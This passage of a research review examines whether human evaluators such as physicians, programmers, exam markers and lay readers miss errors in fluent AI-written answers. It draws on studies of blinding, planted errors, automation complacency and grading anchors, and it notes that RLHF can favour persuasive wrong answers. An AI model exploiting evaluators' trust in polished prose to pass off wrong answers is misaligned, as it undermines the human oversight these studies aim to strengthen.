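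Evaluators sometimes rate AI answers as highly as physicians' answers, even on difficult questions. Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues, which also used clinicians' questions about medicines. Evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers as good as or better than the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. Those evaluators knew who had written the answers and were not independent, which may partly explain why the results differ from Hannover's. Language may also have contributed, since the Hannover researchers entered their questions in German and GPT-3.5 was trained mostly on English text.

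The chatbot's answers were far longer than the physicians' in both studies, so length does not explain why evaluators preferred the chatbot in the forum study but the physicians in Hannover. The median in Hannover was 186 words for the chatbot and 77 for the physicians, and the doctors evaluating the answers preferred the shorter ones almost every time. Evaluators may still favor longer answers when they find nothing seriously wrong, but length did not outweigh an error such as mistaking insulin for a painkiller.

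When evaluators scored accuracy separately, the chatbot scored much lower than physicians in Hannover, about the same on autism and bowel disease, and higher in the German study by Armbruster and colleagues. Scoring accuracy separately makes a result easier to interpret but does not by itself reverse it.

None of these studies changed an answer's style while keeping its claims the same, so they provide only indirect evidence about style bias. The Hannover study does show that professionals can reject fluent answers that contain serious errors in their own field.

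### When the style reveals the author

Blind rating is meant to stop a grader's opinion of AI from affecting the scores. Researchers usually remove the author's name and phrases such as "as an AI", but leave the style unchanged. The three doctors in Hannover identified the chatbot's answers in 98.6%, 100% and 100% of cases. In the bowel disease study, two of the six evaluators said towards the end that they could tell two styles apart.

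Graders can identify the AI's answer more easily when it is paired with a professional's, because they only have to choose between the two. In the forum study, a grader who guessed that the longer answer was the chatbot's would have been right most of the time.

A grader who recognises an AI's answer can mark it down out of distrust or check it more closely for errors. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results. The chatbot would surely have done worse than the centre anyway, since it made errors such as calling insulin a painkiller, which would be wrong from any source. But if the doctors checked its answers more closely, they would have found a larger share of its errors than of the centre's, and the true difference in error rates would be smaller than the reported threefold to eightfold.

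Graders who recognize an answer as AI-written can also rate it too favorably, because they may admire the technology or hope for a striking result. This is a particular risk when the graders are also co-authors, as they were in the forum, Hannover and autism studies.

The experiment by Ruben and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Lay readers trusted the chatbot's answers 0.82 points more than the physicians' when they believed that a physician had written every answer, but only 0.46 points more when they knew the true author of each. If readers in a supposedly blind study recognised every author and reacted in the same way, the study would underestimate the AI text's advantage in trust by almost half. Clinicians may react more or less strongly than these readers.

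Recognising an answer as AI-written can also hide a grader's style bias. Suppose fluent writing raises an AI answer's accuracy score by 0.3 points, but distrust of AI lowers it by the same amount once the grader recognises the style. The two effects would cancel out in the average score, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that style has no influence on the grader.

Researchers could measure how well the blinding worked by asking graders, after each rating, to guess whether an AI or a professional wrote the answer. They could then compare ratings from graders who guessed correctly with those from graders who guessed wrongly. However, graders may recognise the worst AI answers most easily, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of recognition.

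Rewriting all the answers in one style would better hide who wrote them and make the comparison of content fairer. But it would also remove the differences in style that a study of style bias needs. Such a study could instead use a plain and a polished version of every physician's and chatbot's answer. Style would then no longer reveal the author, and researchers could measure its effect separately.

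### Professional work outside medicine

In 2025, OpenAI's GDPval applied blind comparison to a much wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations, including law, engineering, nursing and finance. Professionals from each occupation compared the AI's work with that of an experienced colleague, which was a harder standard to beat than a quick reply on a forum.

Claude Opus 4.1 performed best in the original paper, with graders judging its work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. The paper describes Claude as particularly strong on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, but it describes GPT-5, not Claude, as particularly strong on accuracy.

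The graders were supposed to judge the work as a whole, so this does not mean that they were misled. But a model could win more often by improving its slides while making just as many errors in its calculations.

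## Ratings checked against known errors

In studies where researchers planted errors in answers or had qualified people look for them, raters accepted between about 40% and nearly 90% of the faulty answers. Most of these studies did not vary the style of the text.

### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

Some American health systems now use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. The doctor is supposed to correct each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors do this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors.

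Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

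At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, and the average physician missed two thirds of the errors. Because these figures are so close, about 13 to 15 physicians must have missed each error. Only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must therefore have read each draft closely enough to edit it but still left the error in.

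Physicians missed the typo about as often as they missed the child's ketoacidosis, which is odd because noticing a typo mostly takes attention, while recognising ketoacidosis from a short message takes clinical judgement. If they had missed errors mainly through lack of knowledge, they should have missed the typo much less often. Inattention seems more likely, although some may have seen the typo and thought it too minor to fix.

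The problem with the ketoacidosis draft was also hard to see from the draft alone. It was a generic reply about stomach viruses, and every sentence in such a reply can be true. To see the problem, a physician had to reread the patient's message and think of a diagnosis the draft did not mention.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Psychologists call this automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it is usually right. In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. All but one of the physicians had just sent at least one faulty reply, so the same was true of at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe.

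Neither summary of the study mentions a comparison with human-written drafts. Without one, nobody can attribute the missed errors to the style of AI writing, because physicians might miss just as many in replies drafted by a nurse.

Physicians seem to rely on the drafts less in practice than in this simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which physicians kept the pleasantries from GPT-4's drafts but changed the substance. Those physicians evidently did not accept the content just because they liked the tone. Still, frequent editing does not prove that clinicians catch the errors, since many physicians in the simulation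 edited faulty drafts without correcting the errors.

### Programmers and wrong answers from ChatGPT

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) compared human and ChatGPT answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The researchers used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked each of its answers against the accepted human answer and other sources, such as official documentation. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The work took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer.

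Twelve people (seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer) then rated answers to some of these questions. Each had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and the human answer in random order and in the same format. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. Participants could search the web and run code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it.

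The participants generally judged the human answers to be better. They rated them 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's, and preferred them 65% of the time. But they failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They rated 56 pairs of answers in total and spent an average of about four minutes on each pair, far less than the researchers had spent.

In the study's best-known result, ChatGPT's answer was wrong 77% of the time when participants preferred it. Choosing at random would have given a figure of about 62%, because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so chance could easily explain the difference. The percentages are also approximate, as several do not correspond to a whole number of the 56 pairs.

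Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors. Seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it. These findings are only weak evidence that fluent writing misled the participants. Like the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, they may have been wrong about what influenced them, and a clear explanation differs from a muddled one in content as well as style.

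Six participants said that language style had affected their preferences. Four liked ChatGPT's structured and polite writing, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers.

ChatGPT's tone was only somewhat more assertive than that of the human programmers. In a separate set of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues counted words that a standard dictionary classes as tentative, such as "perhaps", or certain, such as "always". ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words than the programmers, but no more certain words. It also scored 13% higher on a measure of confident and influential language.

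Participants often missed errors that took effort to verify, such as by running the code or reading long documentation. This fits the prediction that style bias should be largest where checking is slow, but it would also happen without style bias, because errors that are hard to check are hard to find in any text. A fair test would also need wrong human answers, but this study used only human answers marked as accepted on Stack Overflow.

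### Lay readers and short medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used AI and human answers of similar length in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions that physicians had answered on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answer them too. GPT-3's answers averaged 40 to 44 words and the physicians' averaged 47, a difference that was not significant.

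Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, judged whether each AI answer was accurate. A "yes" was worth 3 points, a "maybe" 2 and a "no" 1. The researchers classed answers with a total of 10 or more as high in accuracy and the remaining 44% as low. An answer could be classed as low without any physician calling it inaccurate, because three "maybe"s and a "yes" add up to 9.

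In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions and one answer to each, without knowing who had written the answers. They imagined being the patient and rated each answer from 1 to 5, except for validity, which they judged yes or no.

| | Physicians' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
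| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants accepted 87% of the AI's low-accuracy answers and 95% of its high-accuracy answers, a difference of only 8 percentage points. If every low-accuracy answer was wrong, their false acceptance rate was 87%. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the physicians' answers, with no significant difference in validity, trust or completeness.

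Length can't explain these ratings, and assertiveness probably doesn't either. In one published example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The physician answered "No" and explained why. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". If the other answers were similar, a bias towards assertive answers would have favoured the physicians.

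Fluency is a better candidate, because participants said they understood the AI answers more easily. A standard readability formula showed no significant difference, but such formulas measure only the length of words and sentences. They miss the typos and broken grammar that are common in the published examples of the physicians' answers. Nobody tested this explanation by correcting the grammar in the physicians' answers to see whether they would be rated higher.

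### Physicians who knew that the text came from AI

The physicians who judged the AI's accuracy knew they were reading AI-generated text. To see whether this affected their ratings, Shekar and colleagues asked three of them to rate the HealthTap physicians' answers as well. Six other physicians from the same institutions rated both kinds of answers without being told which was which.

Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower than the human ones for accuracy, strength and completeness, while those who did not know it rated the two about equally on all three.

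Shekar and colleagues interpret this as bias against AI. If they are right, some answers they classed as low in accuracy may have been accurate, and the lay readers may have been right to accept them. The 87% false acceptance rate would then be misleading.

But the physicians who knew the source may instead have checked the AI answers more carefully, as the doctors in Hannover may have done. If so, those who did not know it missed real errors, and blind rating removed a useful warning.

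The experiment can't settle this because its only answer key was the physicians' opinions. Different physicians rated the answers in the two conditions, and each answer got only three ratings per condition, so the two groups may have had different standards. A stronger test would plant errors in both AI and human answers and vary whether raters know the source. If knowing the source makes physicians more careful, they should find more of the planted errors in AI answers. If it only makes them harsher, they should give lower scores without finding more errors.

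### Planted errors in texts of similar style

People also miss errors when the texts they compare are similar in style. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini write two answers of about five or eight sentences to each of 100 factual questions. They then planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, in one answer of each pair. They tried to leave the style unchanged, and they corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer.

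Three annotators without special expertise compared the answers. They chose the answer without planted errors in 63% of their judgements, chose the one with planted errors in 19%, and called a tie in 18%. Excluding ties, they chose the answer without planted errors 76.83% of the time.

Some of the right choices must have been lucky. Suppose an annotator who finds a planted error always chooses the other answer, and one who finds nothing either calls a tie or guesses. If *d* is the share of judgements in which the annotator found an error and *g* is the share in which she guessed, then

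$$d + \frac{g}{2} = 0.63, \qquad \frac{g}{2} = 0.19$$

which gives *d* = 0.44. On these assumptions, the annotators found a planted error less than half of the time. The estimate is rough, because an annotator who found an error might still have preferred that answer for another reason, and the other answer may have contained errors that nobody had planted or noticed.

The annotators often missed simple factual errors even though neither answer was noticeably better written, so high rates of missed errors, like those among the physicians and programmers, are not by themselves evidence of style bias. But both answers were fluent AI prose, and that fluency could have made errors harder to notice in both. To test this, researchers would have to plant the same errors in clumsier versions of the answers.

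### Depth of expertise

Some qualified graders know the exact topic much better than others. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using computer science reports written by systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which search for sources and write long answers with citations. The graders were five freelancers, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree.

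In the "near-expert" setting, four of the five graders chose questions in or near their own fields. In the "deep-expert" setting, all five wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and graded reports answering them.

With no answer key, Hwang and colleagues measured how often the graders agreed with an AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge's overall scores matched the graders' overall preferences in 65% of comparisons in the near-expert setting and 57% in the deep-expert setting. They conclude that AI judges are better at imitating near-experts than deep experts.

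That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only 60 comparisons in one setting and 75 in the other, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The questions also differed, and the researchers had to replace one of the report-writing systems between the two settings. Also, agreement with an AI judge doesn't measure accuracy. The deep experts may have disagreed with the judge because they noticed errors it missed, or because they had stronger personal views about what a report should include.

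A follow-up experiment by Hwang and colleagues is more informative about persuasion. They returned to cases where a grader and the AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, and showed the grader the judge's reasons. Graders could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the disagreement a reasonable difference of opinion. They kept their own answer at similar rates in the deep-expert and near-expert settings, 15% to 17% of the time. But graders switched to the judge's answer significantly more often in the near-expert setting, while deep experts were more likely to call the disagreement a reasonable difference of opinion.

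Deeper knowledge may therefore make graders harder to persuade with a written argument. This would fit the view that people rely on ease of reading mainly when they can't recall the relevant knowledge. However, relevance is partly a matter of taste, and the near-experts may have been right to switch.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Until someone tries a new research idea, graders can only judge it by how promising it sounds. Earlier studies found that experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues tested whether this advantage would last once the ideas were tried. They recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either a language model or a human expert. Reviewers then scored the results.

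The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the ideas were tried, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average score of 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. After testing, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The reviewers had overestimated the AI ideas more than the human ones, but the difference between the two scores after testing was not statistically significant, so the results don't show that the AI ideas were worse.

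A persuasive style is one possible reason, and the way the AI ideas were selected is another. The AI system generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Choosing the most promising-looking ideas from such a large pool tends to favour those that look better than they are, much as RLHF can favour persuasive wrong answers.

Reviewers also had experimental results to judge once the ideas had been carried out, whereas before they often had to speculate about whether a method would work. That could explain the fall in effectiveness scores without any style bias. The fall in novelty scores is less clear, since an idea does not become less new when an experiment fails. Reviewers may have noticed similarities to earlier work only when they saw the idea in detail, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else through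 a halo effect.

### Getting raters to check

Hwang and colleagues also had their graders rate each quality of a report separately. The next table shows how often the AI judge's score for a quality matched the graders' overall preference, and how often it matched their rating of that quality.

| Quality scored by the AI judge | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: separate rating | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: separate rating |
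|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 32% | 43% | 23% | 55% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 25% | 58% | 25% | 60% |
| Citations that support their claims | 53% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Claims that citations fully support | 43% | 63% | 49% | 53% |

The match improved greatly for coverage and somewhat for relevance. Even an expert grader's overall preference is therefore a poor guide to what they think of these qualities. Graders spent about 90 minutes on each set of three reports when they gave separate ratings, compared with 45 to 50 minutes when they only ranked the reports.

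For the citation ratings, graders picked five to eight central claims from each report and checked whether the cited sources supported them. This makes claim-by-claim checking practical for texts too long to check in full. Letting graders choose the claims made their ratings hard to compare with the AI judge's, so Hwang and colleagues ran a second test in which both checked the same claims. Agreement then rose to 69% on whether citations fully supported each claim and 75% on whether each citation was relevant. Where they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

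Checking claims one at a time would miss some kinds of error. Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question in 54% of its wrong programming answers. When a user asked how to use public and private access modifiers in C++, for example, ChatGPT explained the benefits of encapsulation, a related idea. Every claim in such an answer could be true, as could every claim in the reply about stomach viruses in the physicians' study, where the error was an omission.

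Search engines and code-running tools make checking easier, but raters may not use them well. Kabir and colleagues' participants had both and still missed many errors. Findeis and colleagues tested such tools on AI judges, using the answers with planted errors. Their program split each answer into factual claims, rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, and searched the web for evidence. GPT-4o, given a simple instruction to pick the better answer, chose correctly 63% of the time without the program and 81% with it.

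Giving GPT-4o access to web search and a code tool without this step-by-step procedure did not noticeably improve its judgements. The procedure also made the judges less accurate on some easier programming tasks, by up to 9 points. If human graders respond the same way, a rule about which claims to check and how to check them would help them more than permission to look things up.

Without any tools, a more detailed instruction raised GPT-4o's share of correct choices from 63% to 78%, almost as large a gain as the fact-checking program produced. Adding the program then raised it only to 80%. Among other things, the instruction told the model to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given. The same step could help human graders notice omissions. A physician who listed possible causes of the child's symptoms before reading the draft might have thought of ketoacidosis, which a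 reply about stomach viruses would not have brought to mind.

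## Whether graders trained on human work miss errors in AI work

Physicians and programmers missed many errors in AI answers, but they might have missed just as many in human ones. Graders may miss more in AI answers, though, because most of them learned to grade on human work, and what they learned about polished writing may mislead them when an AI wrote the answer.

### The argument step by step

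1. In human work, polish and correctness tend to go together. A student who understands a subject usually writes about it more clearly than one who doesn't.
2. Graders learn to trust polish. Anchor answers drawn from human work reinforce the lesson, because most high-scoring samples are well written and most low-scoring ones aren't.
3. AI answers are polished whether they are right or wrong.
4. Graders therefore check polished AI answers too little.

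The evidence is best for the claim that bad AI answers are polished too. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models each write 200 essays for the GRE, an American exam for applicants to graduate school. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that an AI had written any of them. The exam's automated scoring program, e-rater, scored them on the same scale. The table shows four of the models. The two error measures come from e-rater, and lower values mean fewer errors.

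| Writer | Professional raters' average | e-rater's average | Spelling and punctuation errors | Usage errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| People who took the exam in 2021 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.103 | 0.076 |

Vicuna's prose was at least as clean as GPT-4o's by these two measures, yet the professional raters scored its essays 0.8 points lower. Even the 2023 version of Llama, whose essays the raters considered seriously flawed, made fewer such errors than people did. Clean prose was therefore a poor guide to the quality of these essays. But the raters judged quality by how well an essay argued an opinion, and nobody counted factual errors.

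The same study offers some evidence that polish is linked to quality in human work. Developers calibrated e-rater on human essays, and its scores for such essays agree well with human raters' scores. But it gave AI essays higher average scores than the raters did for all ten models, and the largest gap (2.2 points) was for the 2023 Llama, which wrote the worst essays. A grader that learns from human work how polish relates to quality can therefore badly misjudge AI work, at least if the grader is a program that measures features of language.

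The professional raters were also used to human essays, but they gave the AI essays lower scores than e-rater did. Zhong and colleagues think the raters recognised that the AI essays had shallow content. This is evidence against the idea that human graders used to human work miss errors in AI work, but it isn't decisive. The raters' own scores are the only standard in the study, so they may also have overrated the AI essays, though by less than e-rater did.

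There is less evidence that anchor answers teach people to trust polish. Unkelbach's training experiment suggests that people can learn whether easily read statements tend to be true, but his participants judged statements and did not grade with anchors. The link between polish and correctness may also be weaker in professionals' work than in students'. A good lawyer's hurried note can be clumsy but correct, and many of the physicians' answers on HealthTap contained typos.

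Polished writing may now be weaker evidence of ability, even in work that people submit as their own. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. After ChatGPT's release, the essays improved greatly in grammar, style and clarity, but only modestly in substance, such as how well they answered the question. A language model scored these qualities, so the comparison is approximate. Still, graders who use anchors from before 2022 may treat clean prose as better evidence of ability than it now is.

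### A worked example

Suppose a grader gives every polished answer a quick check that catches half of all wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If 10 out of 100 polished human answers are wrong, she catches 5, so 95 answers pass and 5 of them (5.3%) are wrong.

She then grades 100 polished AI answers, of which 30 are wrong. She catches 15, so 85 pass and 15 of them (17.6%) are wrong. If she still expects the risk she knew from human work, she understates it more than threefold. In general, if a share *w* of the answers is wrong and the check catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the share of wrong answers among those that pass is

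$$\frac{w(1-c)}{1-wc}$$

To bring the risk for AI answers back down to 5.3%, she would need a check that catches 87% of the wrong ones.

The grader accepts half of the wrong answers in both human and AI work, so she is no worse at spotting errors in AI answers. But she is wrong to think that passing the same check makes human and AI answers equally safe.

A grader who checks polished answers less carefully would miss a larger share of errors in AI work than in human work if the AI's wrong answers were more often polished. Suppose she catches 90% of wrong answers that are rough and 50% of those that are polished. If 80 of 100 wrong human answers are rough and 20 are polished, she misses 8 rough ones and 10 polished ones, a false acceptance rate of 18%. If all 100 wrong AI answers are polished, the rate is 50%, although she follows the same rule for both.

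These error rates are invented, and the real ones could support the opposite conclusion. If only 4% of polished AI answers were wrong, 2% of those that passed the quick check would be wrong, and a grader who expected 5.3% would be too suspicious. The argument holds only if polished AI answers are wrong more often than polished human ones, and whether they are will depend on the model and the task.

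Apart from the effect of polish, graders could also miss AI errors because these errors differ from human ones. *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (Yeadon, Agra and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which GPT-4 used methods outside the syllabus and made mistakes that people rarely make. An experienced teacher may look for the mistakes students usually make and miss the AI's.

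### Essays and code at Durham

The physics essay study is also one of the closest comparisons of how experienced markers treat human and AI work. Five markers at Durham University graded 30 submissions from students and 30 from GPT-4, without knowing who had written them. Each submission contained five essays of up to about 300 words on the history and philosophy of physics. The students submitted theirs before ChatGPT's release, and all the markers had worked on the course.

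Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, reused these marks to test AI markers. They report that the human markers gave student work an average of 66.2 out of 100 and AI work 66.4, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.31). The 2024 paper gives slightly different averages, 66.9 for students and 65.7 for GPT-4, but chance could also explain the gap between students and GPT-4.

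The markers hardly agreed about which essays were good. Two markers of the same submission differed by 6.84 marks on average, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.054, close to what unrelated rankings would give. If marks depend so little on the essay, strong and weak essays can easily get similar averages. One of the five marking criteria also included a "suitably authoritative, academic style", so the scheme explicitly rewarded some of the stylistic features that could mislead a marker about the facts.

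Even if the markers had agreed perfectly, equal marks wouldn't show whether they had missed errors. Suppose a student essay and an AI essay would each get 72 without errors, and the marker deducts 3 marks for each error they notice. If the marker notices both of the student's two errors but only two of the AI's four, both essays get 66. An AI essay with no errors could also get 66 if its argument was dull. Only a separate count of the errors could distinguish these cases.

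The AI markers, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, tended to give the AI essays lower marks than the students' essays. They may have detected faults that the human markers missed. But their rankings of the essays were almost unrelated to the human markers' average. Nobody can tell whose marks were better without checking the essays' facts.

Human markers did score AI work lower on a coding course in the same department. In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024), three markers graded sets of 14 scientific plots without being told whether students or AI had produced the code. Students averaged 91.9%. GPT-4 averaged 81.1% after the researchers rewrote the assignments to suit it, and GPT-3.5 averaged 30.9% with minimal changes. The 2026 paper pools the AI results and gives averages of 64.3 out of 70 for students and 40.7 for AI.

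The markers could find many faults in the plots quickly, because a missing label or an implausible curve is easy to see. They also agreed with each other much more closely than the essay markers did. The study shows that people used to grading students will mark AI work down when its faults are visible. It doesn't test whether they trust polished work too much, because the AI's plots often looked worse too.

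A reference answer can have a similar effect by making errors easy to see. The 2026 study also used GPT-3.5's answers to short physics questions. For 13 of these answers, all five AI markers gave full marks without a reference answer, while the human markers, who had one, gave zero. These answers looked plausible and used suitable units, but the numbers were wrong. When the AI markers were also given the reference answers, this happened only twice.

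### AI scripts in a real exam

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested markers who didn't know they were in a study. In summer 2023, the researchers used fake student accounts to submit 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 to five psychology modules at the University of Reading. Academics and trained doctoral students marked these scripts among 1,134 real ones.

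The markers flagged only four of the AI scripts for poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI for two of those. The other AI scripts scored about half a grade boundary higher than the students' scripts, or roughly 5 percentage points. In modules with several markers, the markers had held calibration sessions beforehand, but calibrating on ordinary exam scripts evidently didn't stop them from giving AI scripts high marks.

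But GPT-4 may have earned those marks. Scarfe and colleagues did not separately check whether the scripts were correct. They had told GPT-4 to include academic references, so they could have partly checked the scripts by looking these up. The comparison is also uncertain because some students may have used AI themselves. In the one final-year module, the AI scripts scored towards the lower end of the students' range, but there were only three of them.

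*AI, write an essay for me* (2023) reports that schoolteachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays higher than students' essays. ChatGPT used fewer epistemic markers, expressions such as "I think" that indicate how sure a writer is. These results are consistent with assertiveness bias, but also with ChatGPT simply having written better essays.

### Whether graders distrust AI prose

Some graders react against AI writing. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, and to rate how likely it was that an AI had written each one. According to detection software, about half of the essays were probably written by AI. Across random pairs of one AI essay and one human essay, the officers rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

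They gave much lower quality ratings to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. Suspected essays still got lower ratings after the researchers adjusted for a language model's scores of the essays' quality and for whether an AI had probably written them. Applicants also faced a small penalty in actual admissions decisions, where each AI-written essay lowered their estimated chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or 2.6 after adjusting for essay quality.

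The officers were choosing applicants, not checking facts, and the programme had banned AI. They may have been punishing suspected cheating, which a grader of openly AI-generated answers has no reason to do. They also judged quality and authorship together, so they may have suspected AI because an essay was weak.

Even real distrust doesn't necessarily help graders find errors. The grader in the earlier example does a quick check that passes 70 right AI answers and 15 wrong ones. If she dislikes AI prose and rejects a random fifth of the answers that pass, she accepts 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Her false acceptance rate falls from 50% to 40%, but 17.6% of the answers she accepts are still wrong. That share falls only if her distrust leads her to check more carefully.

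### What experience with AI teaches

A stronger objection to the argument is that graders can learn from experience that AI prose is polished even when it is wrong. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked people whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 articles. Half came from American publications and half from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong on only one article.

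Four people without that experience did little better than guessing on the first 60 articles. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also judged just over half of the human ones to be AI-written. Their confidence still averaged 4 out of 5.

The inexperienced readers thought that correct grammar suggested a human author, while the experienced ones knew that people make more grammatical errors than AI does. Experienced readers also noticed words that AI overuses, such as "crucial", as well as formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. Using AI had evidently taught them not to take polish as a sign of a human author, and it might also teach graders not to take it as a sign of a correct answer.

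However, Russell and colleagues tested only whether readers could recognise the author. The articles required no specialised knowledge, and nobody asked the readers to find false claims. People can learn which words an AI uses often just by reading its output, but to learn which kinds of claims it tends to get wrong, they also need to find out whether its claims are true.

Experience may also go out of date. One of the five experienced readers identified at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by the newer o1-pro, and none when o1-pro was told to sound more human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

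The markers in the Durham essay study did much worse, identifying the author correctly 57% to 68% of the time. They marked the essays by early 2024, when few graders had read much AI writing. Graders in 2026 have probably read far more of it, so the problem may be smaller now than it was in these studies of markers from 2023 and 2024.

### Whether training carries over to AI work

The GRE raters provide the most encouraging evidence that ordinary training carries over to AI work. They used the exam's usual scoring guide, which wasn't designed for AI writing, and still separated strong AI essays from weak ones. Their average score for GPT-4o was 2.9 points higher than for the 2023 Llama, while e-rater's was only 1.3 points higher. Their training seems to have helped them judge arguments, but it may not help raters find a wrong date or an invented source.

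Graders can also learn from anchors which marks to expect without learning to recognise good work. This happened with AI markers in the 2026 Durham study. With only the course's marking guidance, they gave the essays an average of 53.6, far below the human average of 66.3. The researchers then showed them five sample submissions with the human markers' scores, and their average rose to 64.0. The combined AI mark was then typically within about 3 marks of the human average, closer than two human markers usually were to each other. The AI markers still couldn't rank the essays as the human markers did.

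If people learn from anchors the way language models do, they could apply their expectations about the quality of human work to AI answers, which is the mistake in the worked example. But people may learn differently. The human markers also disagreed so much about these essays that their scores contained little reliable information about which were better, so even a good learner would have struggled to rank the essays from five examples.

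### A direct test

None of these studies compared graders trained on human anchors with graders trained on AI anchors, so none tests the argument directly. A direct test would randomly assign graders to one kind of anchor, then have both groups grade the same mix of human and AI answers, with the same errors seeded in each kind. Graders wouldn't know who wrote each answer, and would mark each error they found as well as giving a score.

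Mixing real and AI-written work in this way is practical. For *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (2026), expert raters used the same scoring guide to score 96 student essays and 288 simulated ones, without knowing which were which. The study was about producing realistic essays, but its procedure would also suit an experiment on missed errors.

The main result would be the difference between the two groups' gaps, as in this invented example:

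| Graders trained on | Errors missed in human answers | Errors missed in AI answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human anchors | 35% | 50% | 15 points |
| AI anchors | 35% | 40% | 5 points |

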